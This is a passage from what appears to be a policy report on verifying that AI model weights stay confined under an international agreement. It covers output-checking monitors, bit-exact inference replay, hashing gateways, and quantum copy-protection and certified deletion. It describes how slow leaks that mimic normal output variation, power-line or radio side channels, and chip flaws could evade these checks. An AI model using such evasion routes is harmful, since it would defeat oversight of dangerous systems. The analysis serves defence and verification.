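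Slower leaks by a better-informed attacker were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every run. On another, whose honest answers varied more, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. A large service produces 250 answers very quickly, so longer monitoring might catch some of these leaks. It would not catch leaks that look the same as the model's ordinary variation.

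Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that small secrets could still escape at such rates. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit decryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a short story. Checking answers can therefore slow the theft of weights but can't be relied on to protect the key.

### Exact matches

The tests have to tolerate some mismatches because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors could demand an exact match if operators also recorded the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.

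When Cankaya kept these conditions the same, Nvidia chips gave results that were identical down to the last bit, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote software for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of a small model's calculations in the main tests. Inspectors might therefore be able to check an answer without owning or trusting the kind of chip that produced it.

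As with declared training runs, they would need to check only a random sample. Checking 3,200 records would give them a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, but only a 0.3% chance if one record in a million is false. The method is therefore much better at detecting sustained cheating than at detecting a single short message.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical tests, because companies use many combinations of chips and software. That is probably true of commercial services, but a treaty could require a monitored site to use uniform equipment and record every detail, which would make exact matching more realistic.

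Inspectors could also check the second condition by repeating calculations. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the agreed filter on a sample of requests, in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results with those the operator declared. This shows whether the oversight applied to the declared copy, but provides no information about a copy in another building.

### A gateway between rivals

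To check a sample of answers, inspectors need a reliable record of everything that entered and left the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data cable. Each gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors can choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility recalculates the hash and reports whether it matches, without showing the inspectors the data.

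The two governments don't have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters divide the light in each optical fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other side's equipment. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. Some of the replacements have to be random, so each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the equipment combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

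The design still needs testing on real equipment. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. They also want security specialists to try to break the design.

### When the state owns the building

The gateway is useful only if there is no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring of the building to others. But the inspected state controls the site and could try to communicate with its hardware by radio or through the power lines. Rinberg and colleagues likewise assume that attackers don't have unrestricted physical access. A state that owns the building has that access unless inspectors control the doors, the cables and all equipment that comes in or out.

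A company's usual defences against insiders also fail if the government is cheating. Requiring two people to authorise access helps against one corrupt employee, but not if both are following the government's orders. Scher and Thiergart say the security has to withstand the country that operates the data centre, and suggest that countries could run it jointly. Splitting the key would help too, since the host government couldn't approve an extra chip on its own.

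Flaws in chips are harder to deal with. A government can take approved chips apart in its own laboratories for as long as it likes, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a malicious change to the silicon after the chip leaves the factory. Encrypted weights are the most exposed, because a single flaw could reveal the key. Inference verification is less exposed, because inspectors can repeat the calculations on their own machines.

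None of the three mechanisms affects a copy made before the inspectors arrived. Encrypting the declared file doesn't encrypt an older copy on a drive in a safe, and a gateway can't block a transfer that has already happened.

Confinement is therefore most convincing for a model trained inside a sealed site from the start. But under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the most capable models would be old ones whose weights had already spent months or years on machines that no inspector was watching.

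### Protection for a company, proof for a rival

Security that only slows a thief down can help a company a great deal. If stealing a model takes three months, the company's staff have time to notice the intruder and cut off access. Rinberg and colleagues add that a theft lasting months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model.

Delaying a leak is worth less to a rival government. If a treaty restricts a model because it is dangerous, the model may be just as dangerous a year later. The staff who would normally stop a leak may also be responsible for it, in which case inspectors can only report it and hope that other governments respond.

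The company can also rely on its own evidence. Rinberg and colleagues assume an honest verification server, a log that nobody can alter, and a secret random choice of which answers to check. A company can arrange all of these itself, but a foreign government would want to control them jointly, or at least check them independently.

Some security measures make it harder to prove that the weights are confined. RAND's sealed data centre keeps almost everyone out, which would normally include foreign inspectors. To the host, an inspector who can examine every machine is also well placed to steal the weights. Designs such as the gateway try to solve this by giving inspectors hashes instead of data, but an outsider still has to confirm that data cannot leave the building another way.

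*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do.

Governments may still pay for much of this security without a treaty, because they don't want rivals to steal their companies' models. Fewer thefts would mean fewer holders unknown to inspectors. A developer that already keeps its weights in two buildings would also be much easier to inspect than one whose researchers carry them on laptops.

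## Quantum states that cannot be copied

Confining weights to known machines is hard because anyone who can read an ordinary file can copy it. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and cryptographers have used this fact to design banknotes that resist forgery and programs that resist piracy. Something similar might conceivably work for a trained model.

### Why copying fails

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be single atoms or particles of light. A qubit can be in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, like an ordinary bit, or in a combination of the two:

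|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

Here |ψ⟩ is the combined state, and a and b are numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement also leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩, so nobody can work out a and b from a single qubit.

The no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved in 1970 and again in 1982, states that no device can copy every unknown quantum state. The proof uses the fact that quantum operations are linear, meaning that a device acts on each part of a combination separately and the results add up. Suppose a device U could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would have to copy the two basic states:

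U|0⟩|blank⟩ = |0⟩|0⟩

U|1⟩|blank⟩ = |1⟩|1⟩

Because U is linear, these two lines determine what it does to |ψ⟩:

U|ψ⟩|blank⟩ = a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

But two real copies of |ψ⟩ would be

|ψ⟩|ψ⟩ = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

The two results can agree only if a or b is zero, so no such device can exist. If both are 1/√2, for example, measuring the device's two qubits always gives matching answers, but two real copies would disagree half the time.

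The theorem does not prevent someone who knows a and b from preparing as many qubits in that state as they like. A device can also copy qubits that are each in |0⟩ or |1⟩. Ordinary data consists only of 0s and 1s, so writing a model's weights onto qubits in that form would not protect them from copying.

### From banknotes to programs

Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner proposed quantum money, in which each banknote carries a serial number and n photons (particles of light), each in one of four states. The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form the standard basis. The states |+⟩ and |−⟩, which are equal combinations of |0⟩ and |1⟩ with a plus or a minus sign, form the Hadamard basis. Measuring a photon in its own basis reveals its state, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original state.

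The bank keeps a secret list of the states on every note, so it can measure each photon in the right basis. A forger doesn't know the bases. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011) gives (3/4)ⁿ, where n is the number of photons per note, as the highest possible chance that a forger who starts with some genuine notes can end up with one extra and have them all pass the bank's test. With 100 photons per note, that chance is less than one in three trillion.

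In the same paper, first presented in 2009, Aaronson extended the idea to software as quantum copy-protection. A vendor uses an ordinary description of a function f to prepare a quantum state. A customer can use the state to calculate f(x) for any input x, but can't efficiently turn it into two states that both calculate f.

The customer can run such a program more than once, even though measurement normally disturbs a quantum state, because a measurement whose result is almost certain changes the state very little. If the program gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, the customer can restore the state to within √ε of the original. With an error rate of one in a trillion, each run does at most about a millionth of the maximum possible damage.

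Aaronson also proved two limits on copy-protection. First, a pirate with unlimited computing power can break any scheme, so copy-protection has to rely on some calculation being too hard to carry out, which Wiesner's money does not. Second, no scheme can protect a function that a user can learn by running it. If a pirate can use the function's answers to build an imitation that is right 90% of the time, they can hand out as many copies of the imitation as they like, however well the original resists copying.

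### Which programs can have protection

Aaronson showed that any function that cannot be learned from its outputs can be copy-protected if everyone has access to a certain oracle, an imaginary device that people can use but not open. His result left open whether all such functions can be protected without an oracle.

In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2020) proved that none can, under two assumptions. The first is that learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random mistakes, is hard for quantum computers. The second is that there is a suitable form of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a quantum program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

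The counterexample is a program with two long secret numbers, s and t. It returns t only to a user who enters s. It also gives anyone an encrypted copy of s and a locked piece of code that releases the decryption key when given an encrypted copy of t. A user who can only type in inputs never finds s. But a user who holds the program can run it on the encrypted s to produce an encrypted t, and use that to get the decryption key. The user can then read all the secrets and write an ordinary program that does the same thing. This works even if the original program was a quantum state, and the ordinary version can be copied any number of times.

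This program is artificial, and the proof doesn't rule out schemes for more useful programs. Ananth and La Placa also proposed a weaker protection called secure software leasing, in which the user eventually returns the state and can then no longer run the program in the standard way, though a pirated version might still run on modified equipment. Their counterexample also rules out a leasing scheme that works for every unlearnable function, but they built one for compute-and-compare programs, which do a calculation and check whether the result equals a secret value. A password check is the simplest case. The scheme assumes that learning with errors resists even very long quantum attacks, and that programmers can hide certain mathematical structures inside working code.

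Later papers changed the assumptions or widened the class:

- *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) copy-protects password checks without assuming that any calculation is hard, but only if one of the two people who end up with a program runs it honestly.
- *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) gives full copy-protection to the larger class, in a model that treats a hash function as perfectly random.
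- *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) covers cryptographic functions for which a programmer can make a version that works everywhere except on inputs related to a chosen challenge. It needs no oracle, but assumes very strong methods of scrambling code.
- *More is Less* (2026) covers any unlearnable function, even if the pirate starts with several copies, but its proof again depends on an oracle.

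The schemes that work without an oracle do not cover language models. They protect functions built around a secret, such as a password or a decryption key, and a language model has no obvious equivalent.

### A certificate of deletion

Wiesner's two bases also make it possible to prove that someone has deleted a message. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes a sender, Alice, who gives Bob an encrypted message and may later want proof that he can never read it.

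Suppose Alice wants to send the single bit 1. She prepares four qubits:

| Qubit | Alice's basis | Alice's bit | Purpose | Bob's result if he deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 1 | Hides the message | Random |
| 2 | Hadamard | 0 | Tests deletion | 0 |
| 3 | Standard | 0 | Hides the message | Random |
| 4 | Hadamard | 1 | Tests deletion | 1 |

Alice combines the two hiding bits into a mask, 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, just as two governments could combine their parts of a key. She then combines the mask with the message, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and sends Bob this 0 with the qubits. She keeps the list of bases as the key. If she later gives Bob the key, he measures qubits 1 and 3 in the standard basis, works out the mask and recovers the message.

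To delete the message instead, Bob measures all four qubits in the Hadamard basis before he has the key, and sends Alice the results. She checks qubits 2 and 4. His measurement has destroyed the bits in qubits 1 and 3, so the key no longer helps him. If Bob cheats by measuring everything in the standard basis, he keeps the mask but has to guess the two test bits, so he passes one time in four. With 100 test qubits, he would pass less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. The full scheme also uses a hash function, so that knowing part of the mask doesn't help, and adds another random mask.

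The certificate shows that Bob can't recover the message from this ciphertext, even if he gets the key later. It doesn't rule out copies of the message he may have from elsewhere. Bob must also produce the certificate before he receives the key. If he had the key first, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits, write it down, then delete the qubits and produce a valid certificate. An operator that has been running a model from decrypted weights is in this position, so its certificate would not show that it no longer has the weights.

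*Software with Certified Deletion*, by Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. In one of its designs, a user can run a scrambled program and later prove its deletion, because the user never sees the program in ordinary form. The design assumes strong code scrambling that resists quantum computers.

Two papers from autumn 2026 make certified deletion more practical in theory. In *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), the number of qubits grows only in proportion to the amount of data, and anyone can check the certificate. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets the sender use an ordinary connection. However, the recipient can keep a record of everything that passed over that connection, and the record determines the quantum state, so the guarantee is unlikely to hold against someone with unlimited computing power.

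### What laboratories have achieved

Bob needs a memory to hold his qubits until he decides whether to read or delete them, and so does anyone who wants to carry quantum money. Early quantum-money experiments had no such memory and measured the photons at once. *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory* (Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that added one, made from a cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms. The team encoded a key in 28 states of light and stored each for a microsecond, one after another, so the memory never held the whole banknote. They calculated that the money would stay secure for up to 6 microseconds of storage.

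The memory returned about 77% of the light. It has to return more than half, or a cheat with better equipment could give half the photons to one shop and half to another, and both would attribute the missing photons to normal losses. A state exploits measurement error in much the same way when it hides diverted plutonium in its material unaccounted for (MUF).

Some materials can preserve a quantum state far longer. *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) reports a record of up to 18 hours in a material containing rare-earth elements. It still calls quantum memory a "key and unsolved challenge", because a useful device must also accept many states and return them on demand. *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026) describes the long-term memory that Wiesner's money needs as "way out of reach, even today", and implements a token that avoids quantum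 storage.

In a larger experiment, Yamaguchi, Rullkötter and colleagues (2026) used up to 154 qubits on an IBM quantum processor to make 77 encrypted clones of one qubit (*Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will*). A user can decrypt any one of them, but this uses up the decryption key, which is itself a quantum state, and the other 76 become unreadable. The result is consistent with the no-cloning theorem because there is still only one usable copy. Encrypted clones would nevertheless make a protected program harder for an inspector to find, because its holder could spread them over many sites and choose later which one to use.

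### Tying a program to a place

Inspectors would like to know that a model can run in one data centre and nowhere else. *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (Bartusek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this and mentions a language model in an authorised data centre as a possible use.

The test builds on quantum position verification. Two verifiers on either side of a location send signals timed to arrive there together, and require an answer too quickly for anyone further away to have received both signals and replied. A team of impostors could copy and forward ordinary signals to fake the right timing, but quantum signals make this much harder. NIST (2026) announced a laboratory demonstration in November.

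Position verification shows only that at least one member of a team is at the location. In the new design, the right answers also require a particular quantum state that nobody can copy. Bartusek and colleagues proved that anyone who passes can compute a secret function at that location, and that nobody can compute it anywhere else at the same moment. This works for any function that could be copy-protected, even if nobody has found a way to do it.

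The proof assumes perfect code-scrambling, noiseless transmission and a world with one dimension of space, and the states are difficult to make. The verifiers also choose the function in secret at the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover a function that the data centre's operator already knew. Under a treaty, inspectors would therefore have to supply the model themselves.

### Could any of this protect a trained model?

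Better hardware might remove some of the obstacles. Storing a 1-terabyte model at one qubit per bit would take about 50 billion times as many qubits as Yamaguchi and colleagues used, and the qubits would have to keep their states for months instead of microseconds. To run a copy-protected model, the holder would also need a quantum computer that could do all the model's arithmetic. This is far beyond any current machine, but no known law of physics forbids it.

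Other obstacles would remain even with perfect quantum computers. Training produces weights as ordinary data, and a developer that encodes them in a quantum state can keep the original file. Inspectors would then still need proof of erasure for each machine. A developer might conceivably train a model inside a quantum device that never releases the weights, but the training data and code would still be ordinary files, and the developer could use them to run the training again.

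Another limitation of copy-protection is that it restricts customers but not the vendor, which can make as many programs as it likes. Under a treaty, inspectors need to check the developer and its government. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (2024) has the same limitation, although it deals with real neural networks. A server sends the weights to a client as pulses of light, then examines the returning light to limit how much a dishonest client could have learned. For each use, the server sends a different set of weights that gives the same answers, so that small leaks don't add up. This may protect a company's model from its users, but the server still has an ordinary copy.

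Distillation is a problem for quantum copy-protection too. Aaronson showed that learnable functions cannot be copy-protected, so no quantum encoding can prevent distillation while users can still query the model. It is unclear how closely an imitation can match a frontier model, but an inexact imitation may still be dangerous.

A more realistic use would protect a decryption key instead of the weights. Suppose a developer leaves an encrypted backup of its model with a foreign custodian, along with the 256-bit key inside a ciphertext of the kind Broadbent and Islam designed. The ciphertext would probably need thousands of qubits at most. If the custodian later deleted the qubits and returned a valid certificate, the developer would know that the custodian could never read the backup, even if the developer's own records leaked. The custodian's government still could not verify how many copies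 the developer had kept.
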